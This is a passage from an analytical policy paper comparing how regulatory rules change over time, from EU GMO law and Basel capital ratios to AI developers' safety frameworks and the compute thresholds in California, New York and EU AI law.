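Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight other associations went to court to have new forms of mutagenesis regulated, arguing that herbicide-resistant crops might harm health and the environment however breeders made them. On 25 July 2018 the EU's highest court largely agreed. The judges reasoned that directly changing a plant's genome could have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene, and that the new techniques could produce modified varieties far faster than the old ones (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs*, 2018).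 They concluded that exempting the new techniques would defeat the directive's purpose of preventing harm. Only techniques with a long safety record kept the exemption.

Many plant scientists were dismayed. EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes Professor Jansson, who complained that a gene-edited cabbage he had grown became a GMO overnight, although the plant had not changed. His complaint shows the weakness of a trigger based on technique. Two plants with the same mutation could face completely different rules because one breeder had used chemicals and the other CRISPR.

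The farmers' union also had a point. If the court had read the exemption broadly, a clause written for random mutations would have covered a much more powerful technology without any legislator deciding that it should. As technology changed, the old trigger could therefore regulate harmless plants too strictly or let risky ones escape assessment. Training compute is a similar trigger for AI models, because it reflects how a developer made a model and only indirectly what the model can do.

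Reform took most of a decade. According to the European Commission, governments asked for a study in November 2019, the Commission published it in April 2021, and it proposed a new regulation on 5 July 2023. The Parliament adopted its position in April 2024, but the governments did not agree on theirs until March 2025. Negotiators reached a deal that December, and the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old rules still cover gene-edited plants until then.

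The Council of the European Union's *Draft Statement of the Council's Reasons* (2026) describes how the new system will sort plants from certain new genomic techniques into two categories, as long as they contain no foreign DNA. Category 1 plants have changes that could also have occurred naturally or through conventional breeding, which officials will check against limits on the size and number of modifications. Once a public authority has confirmed this, the plants are exempt from GMO law. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and stay under GMO law, with somewhat more flexible risk assessment.

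The reform moves only partway from regulating the technique to regulating the result. Breeders who use CRISPR must still ask an authority to confirm a plant's status, while those who use older mutagenesis need not. Seed labels must identify category 1 plants, and organic farmers may not use these plants. Category 1 also excludes plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). Plants with foreign DNA remain under the old law. So do gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms, for which the EU still has no separate pathway (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026).

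This is layering, in Mahoney and Thelen's sense of adding rules without removing the old ones. It had a practical reason, since other laws had come to rely on the EU's definition of a GMO. In the 2018 case, for example, the Court held that the directive on marketable seeds used the same concept, so its ruling changed the meaning of both laws. A special regulation for certain plants left the definition in place for everything else.

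The old trigger also had supporters. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note prepared before the governments voted, lists Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia as opponents and Belgium as abstaining. The Parliament had wanted labels on category 1 products throughout the food chain but gave this up in the final deal. One of its successes was the exclusion of herbicide-tolerant plants, which answers a worry the farmers' union had raised in the French case.

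The definition of lock-in assumes that the people concerned would now choose something else, but here they disagreed. It seems that a majority favoured some reform before June 2026 and that the procedure delayed it. Procedure caused only part of the delay, though, because much of the time went on bargaining between people who wanted different things.

### Comparing the three cases

| Case | Parameters | Architecture | Framing |
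|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | Most levels changed several times; daily PM10 limit the same since 1987 | New substances and averaging periods; still one limit per pollutant | Harm still attributed to individual pollutants |
| Bank capital | 8% total unchanged since 1988; weights and capital definitions revised | Rebuilt in 1996, 2004, 2010 and 2017; internal models limited late | Broadened after the crisis; risk-weighted capital still central |
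| GMOs | Few numbers until the 2026 reform | Technique trigger in use since 1990; partial replacement for plants from 2028 | Naturalness still the dividing line |

In these cases, neither parameters nor architecture was consistently easier to change. The EPA changed its levels more readily than its method, as Hall and Sabatier would expect, but the Basel Committee changed its method more readily than its best-known number.

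In this small sample, the number of parties who must agree to change a part looks like a better guide to its persistence than its depth or the number of outside rules that depend on it. Much depended on the ozone limit. By 1991 the EPA had classed 371 counties as failing to meet it, and a stricter limit would make life harder for officials and businesses in many of them. The EPA still tightened the limit, which it could do alone, so dependence does not fully explain why some parts last and others change. The 8% capital ratio survived, and changing it required agreement among dozens of authorities. Changing the GMO trigger also required the consent of many parties, and the trigger survived while legislators added new rules around it.

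A part can also survive because people have found a way around it. Basel regulators could change the effect of the 8% by changing the weights. European breeders had no such way around the GMO trigger, since they could not alter the legal status of CRISPR. The unchanged number was therefore much less of a problem than the unchanged trigger, even though both lasted for decades.

Framing was the most stable layer in all three cases. The GMO reform is the most striking example, because legislators changed the trigger but kept the distinction between natural and unnatural changes to an organism. The 1990 law drew that distinction by technique. From 2028, the test will be whether a plant's changes could have occurred naturally or through conventional breeding. They could instead have chosen to assess every new crop by its traits, however it was produced. The list of excluded traits is a small step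 in that direction, but it applies only to plants made with the new techniques.

This agreement across the cases deserves some caution because the table describes the framings broadly, and a broad description can cover a good deal of change. Someone who described the framing of bank regulation before 2008 more narrowly, as "the safety of individual banks," would conclude that it changed after the crisis.

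Three cases are also too few to establish a pattern, and they are not a random sample, since the 8% ratio and the GMO trigger are well known because they lasted so long. They can show that a number can outlast the architecture around it, or that technology can overtake a trigger years before legislators fix it, but not how often either happens. A fair estimate would need a list of rules compiled when they were adopted, including the many now forgotten.

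These institutions also differ from AI companies. The EPA has a legal duty to review its standards, and outsiders can sue if it doesn't. The Basel Committee can revise its standards only if its members agree, and the members then have to put the changes into national rules. A company revising its own safety framework needs no such agreement, so it should find both numbers and procedures easier to change. But there may be nobody who can force it to review them, and the history of the ozone limit suggests that even an agency with a legal deadline can leave a number alone for 14 years.

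## What successive versions of company frameworks show

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test of whether companies can easily change every layer of their own frameworks, because Anthropic has revised it more often than any other developer has revised its own. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and seems to be the latest version, ends with a changelog covering all nine versions.

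The procedure for changing the policy is short and doesn't require the agreement of any government or other company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose a change. The board then approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

### Sorting Anthropic's revisions by layer

The table sorts the eight revisions by layer. A question mark means that the coding is doubtful.

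| Version | Parameters | Architecture | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Test interval up from three to six months; no more 1% elicitation budget or 6× buffer; new AI research threshold | An argued case instead of fixed tests; autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint | Narrower meaning of "AI Safety Level" (?) |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New weapons threshold; two AI research thresholds instead of one | No more duty to define the next level's tests in advance | – |
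| 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders outside the scope of the security standard | – | – |
| 3.0, February 2026 | One AI research threshold again; new list of risks | No implied pause or distant safety levels; new recommendations, roadmap and risk reports | Risk as a problem of the whole industry (?) |
| 3.1, April 2026 | New wording for the AI research threshold | Explicit freedom to pause (?) | – |
| 3.2, April 2026 | – | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve reviewers | – |
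| 3.3, May 2026 | New threshold for novel weapons | New rules for reports on single models (?) | – |
| 3.4, July 2026 | New conditions for the AI research threshold | Duty to disclose redactions (?) | – |

On this coding, Anthropic clearly changed parameters in seven of the eight revisions, architecture in four and framing in none. This is the order one would expect from Hall and Sabatier. But if the doubtful entries count, architecture also changed in seven revisions, and only framing changed less often.

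Three of the doubtful entries are small. In version 3.1, Anthropic stated that it could pause development even when the policy did not require it, but it says it had always been free to do so. In version 3.3, it adjusted its rules for analysing a single model between regular reports, which could be a change of timing or only of detail. In version 3.4, it required itself to disclose redactions, which it had already done in its previous report.

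The change to the autonomy threshold in version 2.0 is harder to classify. The table lists it as architecture because it altered what staff would do if they found that a model could copy itself and adapt without human help, although the threshold looks like a parameter because it is one item in a list. Under version 1.0, that finding would have triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic later decided that the ability did not justify them, and made the threshold a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing and faster preparation.

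The two framing entries are doubtful because Anthropic changed how it described danger more than where it looked for it. In version 2.0 it stopped using "AI Safety Level" for models and kept the term for safeguards. In version 3.0 it began to treat risk as something all leading developers create together, but still looked for it mainly in individual models' capabilities.

A count like this is a crude measure because each revision can contain many changes. Version 2.2 amended one footnote and version 3.0 replaced the whole document, yet each counts once. The count is also a poor guide to how hard each change was to make. A company might change a threshold three times because the edit is trivial, and change its rules on pausing once after a long internal fight, and the difference may not be clear from its changelog. Anthropic's changelog has two sentences on version 3.0 and about a page on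 version 3.4.

The count also leaves out changes now made outside the policy. Since February 2026, Anthropic has kept its safety goals in a separate roadmap. One goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as its outside testers do. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal in October, ahead of a January 2027 target, and removed it from the roadmap. The policy's version number did not change during this time.

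### Three numbers and a moving threshold

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy called for a full round of tests every three months. Anthropic doubled the interval to six months in version 2.0 because it found that the shorter one led its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. Anthropic (2026) also disclosed on its page of policy updates that its latest round of tests had finished three days late. The interval was easy to change because the old number was inconvenient, one company controlled it, and the rest of the rule worked just as well with a new one.

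Anthropic removed two other numbers in the same revision. It had planned to use 1% of compute on elicitation, or trying to draw out everything a model can do. It had also set a sixfold buffer so that its tests would give a warning while a model was still well short of a dangerous threshold. It replaced both with general requirements, explaining that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer.

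Losing the buffer mattered because the policy's testing schedule depended on it. The policy called for new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing. With a sixfold buffer, a model that passed one round of tests should have faced the next before it could reach the threshold, but without the buffer it might have reached the threshold first.

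The threshold for automated AI research has changed more often than any other part of the policy. The threshold covers models that could speed up AI development so much that other dangers arrive very quickly.

- In version 2.0 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.
- In version 2.1 it split this in two. The lower threshold was the ability to automate entry-level research work fully, and the higher one was the ability to accelerate progress dramatically.
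- In version 3.0 it went back to a single threshold, a model able to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.
- In version 3.1 it explained that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, as opposed to doubling researchers' productivity.
- In version 3.4 it decided that a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, however much slower it would be without AI tools.

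Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard because progress compounds. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Fitting two such years into one would require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The change in version 3.4 excludes cases in which AI tools only offset a slowdown. If progress would otherwise have slowed to half its old pace, tools that restored that pace would have doubled the rate of progress, but AI would be improving no faster than before. Anthropic chose not to count this because the old trend might simply continue. It wanted the threshold to mark the point at which AI systems begin to improve AI at an accelerating rate, and said this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

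A company could revise a parameter repeatedly because it is easy to change or because it is hard to define, and both seem true here. Readers' questions prompted the edit in version 3.1, and further discussion prompted the one in version 3.4. Anthropic was free to change the wording but had trouble finding one that worked. If the parameter were locked in, Anthropic would be unable to adopt a better wording even when one was available.

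The 2026 edits also seem to have gone in one direction, which matters on Howlett and Cashore's account of how small changes add up. Anthropic dropped the lower of its two thresholds, chose the more demanding reading of the other, and then excluded a further case. Even so, the threshold could still be met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) quotes an amended prospectus of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably had not. The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has seen.

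Outsiders placed the crossing earlier than Anthropic did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, though METR agreed the risk of catastrophe from them was low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought "dramatic acceleration" had probably begun. After five attempts to define the threshold, well-informed people could still disagree about whether Anthropic's models had crossed it.

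### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the strongest evidence that a company can dismantle the structure of its own framework. *Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as a public promise not to train or release potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards keep the risks acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready. The safeguards came in steps called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The company put ASL-3 in place in May 2025 and expected to need stricter levels as its models improved.

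*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes what changed. Anthropic removed the language that implied a pause, along with the safety levels beyond the next step. It also dropped the requirement to make a case, once a model could automate an entry-level researcher's work, that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

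Anthropic added three things:

- Industry-wide recommendations describe what it thinks every leading developer should do at each capability threshold. It promises to promote them, but not to follow them alone.
- A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for its own safety work. The goals are public but not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress.
- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. Version 3.0 made outside review compulsory only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

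Some of Anthropic's remaining promises depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match their level of protection.

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. If it stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing these tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take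 so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

The company had also hoped governments would step in before it reached the stricter levels, but they had moved slowly. It thought one company might be unable to provide some of the protections at those levels. It could have defined the levels loosely enough to meet them, but it believed this would defeat their purpose. As a further reason, Williams and Freund report that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could bring costly safeguards or a pause.

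Williams and Freund agree that the collective problem is real, but criticise how Anthropic responded. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal of serious danger, and a worrying Risk Report will not have the same effect. Many other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they may now weaken their own without adding reports or roadmaps. Williams and Freund argue that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

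Even so, their view became more favourable after a negative first reaction. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the old commitment had an escape clause. By the second version, this clause let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They would rather Anthropic were open about its limits than leave a promise in place that it would not honour.

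The change needed only the usual internal approvals and came less than two and a half years after the first version. But thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes future cooperation between developers and governments harder. Nobody seems to have reacted so strongly when Anthropic doubled the interval between tests. Changing the architecture may therefore cause more backlash than changing a parameter, though Anthropic was evidently able to withstand it.

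The rewrite is weaker evidence of how easily a company could make its duties stricter, because competition was already pushing towards lighter ones. Anthropic's argument implies that tightening them is harder. If a strict duty is worth having only when every leading developer accepts it, one board can loosen the duty but many companies must agree to tighten it. In the older cases, the parts that needed many parties' consent seemed to last longest, but here the number of parties who must agree depends on whether a duty is being loosened or tightened.

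Dropping the commitment did not rule out pausing, either. On 30 November 2026, nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A framework's text is therefore an imperfect guide to what the company will do.

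Decision-making authority has changed little across versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to ask for an outside review, but the reviewer can only comment.

### Changes that companies did not announce

The coding above relies on Anthropic's own account of what it changed, which may be incomplete. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much the companies leave out. Zhu collected every public version that could be found of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with the accompanying changelogs, marked-up copies and announcements. Seven developers had published at least two versions, and from these Zhu traced twelve revisions commitment by commitment.

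The method's first step is to match each commitment in the old version with its counterpart in the new one, and decide whether it became stronger, became weaker, moved elsewhere or disappeared. A change counts as material if it affects something like the commitment's scope, its threshold or how firmly it binds the company. The second step is to read only the company's own account of the revision. The change was announced if a reader would learn from that account that this commitment had changed in this direction, partly announced if the account mentions only the general kind of commitment, and silent otherwise.

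Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what had changed, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The companies fully announced 140 of these, partly announced 134 and did not mention 118. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 30%, or 64% if partly announced changes are counted as unannounced.

One unannounced change was to Anthropic's pause commitment. Version 1.0 committed the company to pause scaling, delay deployment or both whenever it could not meet the required safety level. Version 2.0 instead committed it to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", using temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Zhu found no mention of this in Anthropic's account, in which the company said it was maintaining its commitment to adequate safeguards. A rule about pausing training survived until version 3.0, but the architecture had begun to loosen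 in 2024, well before the change that drew so much criticism.

A marked-up copy, or redline, solves most of this problem because it shows every edit. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions (Zhu counts seven revisions, but nine versions make eight), but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. One unannounced change in that version removed the duty to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also announced a schedule for its new Risk Reports without saying that it had dropped the requirement to run new tests after a fourfold increase in compute.

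Zhu also found that companies mostly loosened their existing commitments. Of 306 changes to these commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. Including the 173 new commitments lowers the share to about 48%. On the strict reading, which counts partly announced changes as silent, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33% and 30%, so the difference comes mainly from partly announced changes.

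These figures depend heavily on judgement. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and other runs and versions of Claude checked it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied. Zhu resolved the disputed cases, and no other person coded the documents independently. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had changed, but less well on whether the company had announced the change. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The study doesn't compare these companies with other industries, so it is hard to say whether 64% is unusually high.

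The study is still a useful check on the idea that parameters change more often than architecture, although its categories do not match the three layers and can only be sorted into them roughly. Across all twelve revisions, 166 material changes fell in categories that are mostly architecture (86 in governance, 60 in the consequences of a test result and 20 in the involvement of outsiders), and 164 fell in categories that are mostly parameters (69 in triggers and thresholds, 65 in methods and 30 in the scope of testing). These are not rates of change, because the study does not give the number of commitments in each category at the start, but the counts show no tendency for companies to leave their architecture alone.

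### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI and Meta have each published two versions of their frameworks, and Google DeepMind has published four. The table gives Zhu's counts for the revisions the study traced, with Anthropic's two for comparison.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
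| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |

When companies changed parameters, they most often removed a number. Google DeepMind had defined one of its AI research thresholds as progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, "e.g. 2x". In version 3.0 it compared progress only with "historical rates", though it said in its announcement that it had sharpened its definitions. xAI replaced a numerical limit on dishonest answers with a general test of acceptable risk, and the Korean company Naver dropped a rule that a sixfold gain in performance would prompt an early assessment. Anthropic also removed its 1% and 6× figures, although it has since added new numbers, such as the doubling in its AI research threshold.

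Unlike these companies' numbers, the 8% capital ratio survived while regulators rebuilt the rules around it. Many countries used the 8%, whereas each company was the only user of its own number. This fits the idea that a number lasts when other rules depend on it. But a company also has a motive to remove a number that outsiders could hold against it, and the version histories aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

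Architecture changed at all three companies. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Its changelog lists this change but omits two others. OpenAI's promise to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models became a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. The company also decided that models derived from one below the High threshold would not ordinarily need additional safety measures.

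Google DeepMind's version 3.0 likewise allowed the company to consider its competitors' models when deciding whether to release its own. It also replaced three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function". Meta changed the consequence of reaching its High threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and said so in its changelog. Meta now needs strong evidence that its safeguards can withstand attacks before it releases a model that reaches this threshold.

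The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all allow competitors' behaviour to affect the company's own duties. This exception is probably the clearest example of framework architecture spreading between companies. It could also be hard to remove, because a company that dropped it alone would accept limits that its rivals had not. No company has tried to remove it, so this is only a guess.

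OpenAI may provide the next test. Zhu's September 2026 collection contains only the beta and the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, and there is no sign yet of the broader approach the company announced in August. Little can be inferred from a delay this short, since OpenAI took 16 months to replace the beta.

Microsoft's February 2026 revision shows how a voluntary review interval can become tied to outside rules. The company had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, but changed this to at least every twelve. In its changelog, Microsoft said it was aligning the schedule with regulatory obligations. The new figure probably comes from the European code of practice, which calls for a review at least every twelve months. Microsoft can still hold the discussion more often, but it has less reason to now that a yearly review satisfies the regulator.

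## What the laws fix and how each part can be amended

Microsoft tied its review interval to rules it cannot change alone, and other developers now have to fit their frameworks to similar rules. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has a code of practice that developers can follow to help show that they comply with the Act.

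SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the company that writes it. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets its capability thresholds, reduces the risks it finds and uses outside assessors. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A committee of the California State Assembly noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these documents.

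The legislature made some decisions itself in all three layers. It set the thresholds for who must comply. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heavier duties apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The legislature also defined the danger and chose the duties, such as publishing a framework and publishing a report on each new model by the time it is released.

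A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

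New York adopted the same numbers and definition through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The AI Act reserves its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it.

### Who can change each part

| Layer | Part | Who can change it | Procedure | Schedule |
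|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | SB 53: 10^26 FLOP, $500 million | Legislature | New statute; Department of Technology can recommend one | Report by 1 January 2027, then yearly |
| Parameters | RAISE: same figures | Legislature | New statute; oversight office can recommend one | Yearly report from 2028 |
| Parameters | AI Act: 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Delegated act, which Parliament or Council can block | No fixed date |
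| Architecture | SB 53: framework and release reports | Legislature | New statute | None |
| Architecture | RAISE: same duties | Legislature; office can add reporting duties | New statute, or rules made by the office | Yearly report from 2028 |
| Architecture | AI Act: duties for models with systemic risk | Parliament and Council | New regulation, on a Commission proposal | Periodic evaluation |
| Architecture | Code of practice: detailed commitments | AI Office and the participants it convenes | Redrafting; Commission then judges whether the code is adequate | Regular monitoring, no set interval |
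| Framing | SB 53: "catastrophic risk" | Legislature | New statute | None |
| Framing | RAISE: same definition | Legislature | New statute; office can recommend one | Yearly report from 2028 |
| Framing | AI Act: "systemic risk" | Parliament and Council | New regulation, on a Commission proposal | Periodic evaluation |

In California's yearly review, the Department of Technology can only make recommendations, which the legislature is free to ignore. The review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", all of which concern who must comply. The legislature evidently expected its numbers to go out of date, but it did not include the definition of "catastrophic risk" in the review.

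The department must also consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour the present kind of trigger, which is based on training compute. A developer can estimate training compute beforehand but can generally measure a model's abilities only after training, as the research institute LawAI points out in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. The department could therefore easily recommend a new compute threshold, but it would have trouble recommending a capability test.

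New York's oversight office, a new body within the Department of Financial Services, has more scope. It can recommend updates to any part of the Act and make rules to implement it, including extra reporting duties. It probably cannot change the Act's definitions on its own, because agency rules generally cannot override a statute's definitions.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is also more awkward to amend than its compute threshold. The 10^26 figure appears once, in the Business and Professions Code, and the law's whistleblower rules in the Labor Code refer back to it. The definition of catastrophic risk appears in full in both codes, so an amendment would need to change it in both places. The two codes already define "critical safety incident" differently. If a model theft leads only to property damage, the theft itself counts as an incident under the Labor Code but not under the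 Business and Professions Code.

California's review seems to have changed no numbers so far, and it has had little chance to, because its first report is not due until 1 January 2027. The Commission has had longer, but there is no sign that it has used its power to amend the 10^25 figure.

An amendment clause identifies who may change a rule but doesn't show whether they will. The EPA, for example, went 14 years between ozone decisions. The lack of a clause is also weak evidence of lock-in, because a legislature can amend any statute. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed a replacement text on 27 March 2026, before anyone had to comply with the original. Officials can also change a rule's effect without changing its text, for example by rarely enforcing it.

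The European threshold could go out of date without doing much harm, because it creates only a presumption. As LawAI explains, the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact, based on criteria such as its benchmark results, training data and number of users. Officials could therefore apply the rules to a worrying model even if the threshold had become useless, much as bank regulators worked around the 8% ratio by changing risk weights. California has no such alternative, so even a dangerous model is not a frontier model there if it was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

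### How a stopgap number spread

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order broadly defined the models it was concerned with, such as those that could make it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. Biden directed the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the department set them, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP if they had used mainly biological sequence data.

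So the figure began as a placeholder. It was also slightly above what developers had used, which according to LawAI was no more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP for the most capable models of the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the number already appeared in state bills.

| Text | Test | How it could be updated |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological data | Commerce could replace the whole test |
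| California's SB 1047, May 2024 version | 10^26 FLOP, or performance similar to a 2024 model of that size | Performance test would adjust to more efficient training |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | 10^26 FLOP and a training cost above $100 million | An agency could change the compute figure from 2027, but not the cost |
| SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | Legislature, after advice |
| RAISE, as amended in March 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | Legislature, after advice |

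The compute test in all five texts uses the same phrase, "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", but the drafters gave officials less and less power to change it. Commerce could have replaced 10^26 with a different kind of test. The agency in the final version of SB 1047 could have changed only the figure, and the agencies in the two enacted laws can only recommend that others change it.

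SB 53 and the RAISE Act changed the test in one way, by counting the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. Developers who use a lot of computing on a model after its first training run may therefore reach the threshold sooner.

More efficient algorithms work in the opposite direction. Suppose they become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example of compounding progress. Three years after the executive order, a developer could match a 2023 model of 10^26 FLOP with far less computing:

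10^26 ÷ (3 × 3 × 3) ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is well below even the European threshold. The rate is only an illustration, and developers have mostly used efficiency gains to build better models rather than smaller ones. But the threshold could miss a model that a smaller developer builds with an efficient method. The Californian legislature seems to have known this, because it stated in SB 53 that such models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then require new legislation.

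European negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, a few weeks after Biden signed his order. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* quotes an estimate by Austria's regulator that Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3 405B, an openly available model, which is almost four times the European threshold but less than half the American one. The European rules also set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model normally counts as general-purpose.

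New York chose 10^26 partly to match California. The original RAISE Act combined the figure with a $100 million training cost (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Governor Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments addressed her concerns by bringing the Act into line with SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

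This makes the figure somewhat like one of Schelling's focal points. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, a developer whose model fell between the two thresholds would be exempt in California but still have to comply in New York. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for the other. A federal law could break the deadlock, since California's department must recommend following a federal definition as far as it fits the purposes of California's law.

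It is still too early to call 10^26 locked in. No legislature is known to have tried to change it and failed, and New York was willing to drop its $100 million test within months. The figure may also survive because it does little harm. The revenue test already limits the heavier duties to a few rich companies, most of which probably train models well above 10^26 FLOP. But now that the figure has been copied, two legislatures would have to change it together, where one department could once have replaced it.

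### The case for letting officials update definitions

LawAI argues that a legislature may do better to write a general definition and authorise an agency to fill in the details. Statutes are slow to pass and opponents have many chances to block them, whereas an agency can act more quickly and often knows more about the technology. But a statute has greater democratic legitimacy than an agency rule and is harder to overturn in court. Combining the two could give a law a stable purpose and a number that can be updated as the technology changes.

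American export controls on supercomputers show what can happen otherwise. In the 1990s the controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, in millions of operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

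The supercomputer case supports quick updating, but it also shows that changing a number is not always enough. Officials revised the number many times, and the rule still failed because the rest of it no longer suited the technology. The final version of SB 1047 would have had the same weakness, since its agency could change the compute threshold but not replace compute with another measure.

Agencies can also be slow. A federal agency must normally publish a proposed change, invite comments and respond to them, which can take from several months to several years. It then usually waits 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. Rules with large economic effects also go through a White House review, which typically adds several months. An agency can skip some of these steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule on selling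 AI chips to China.

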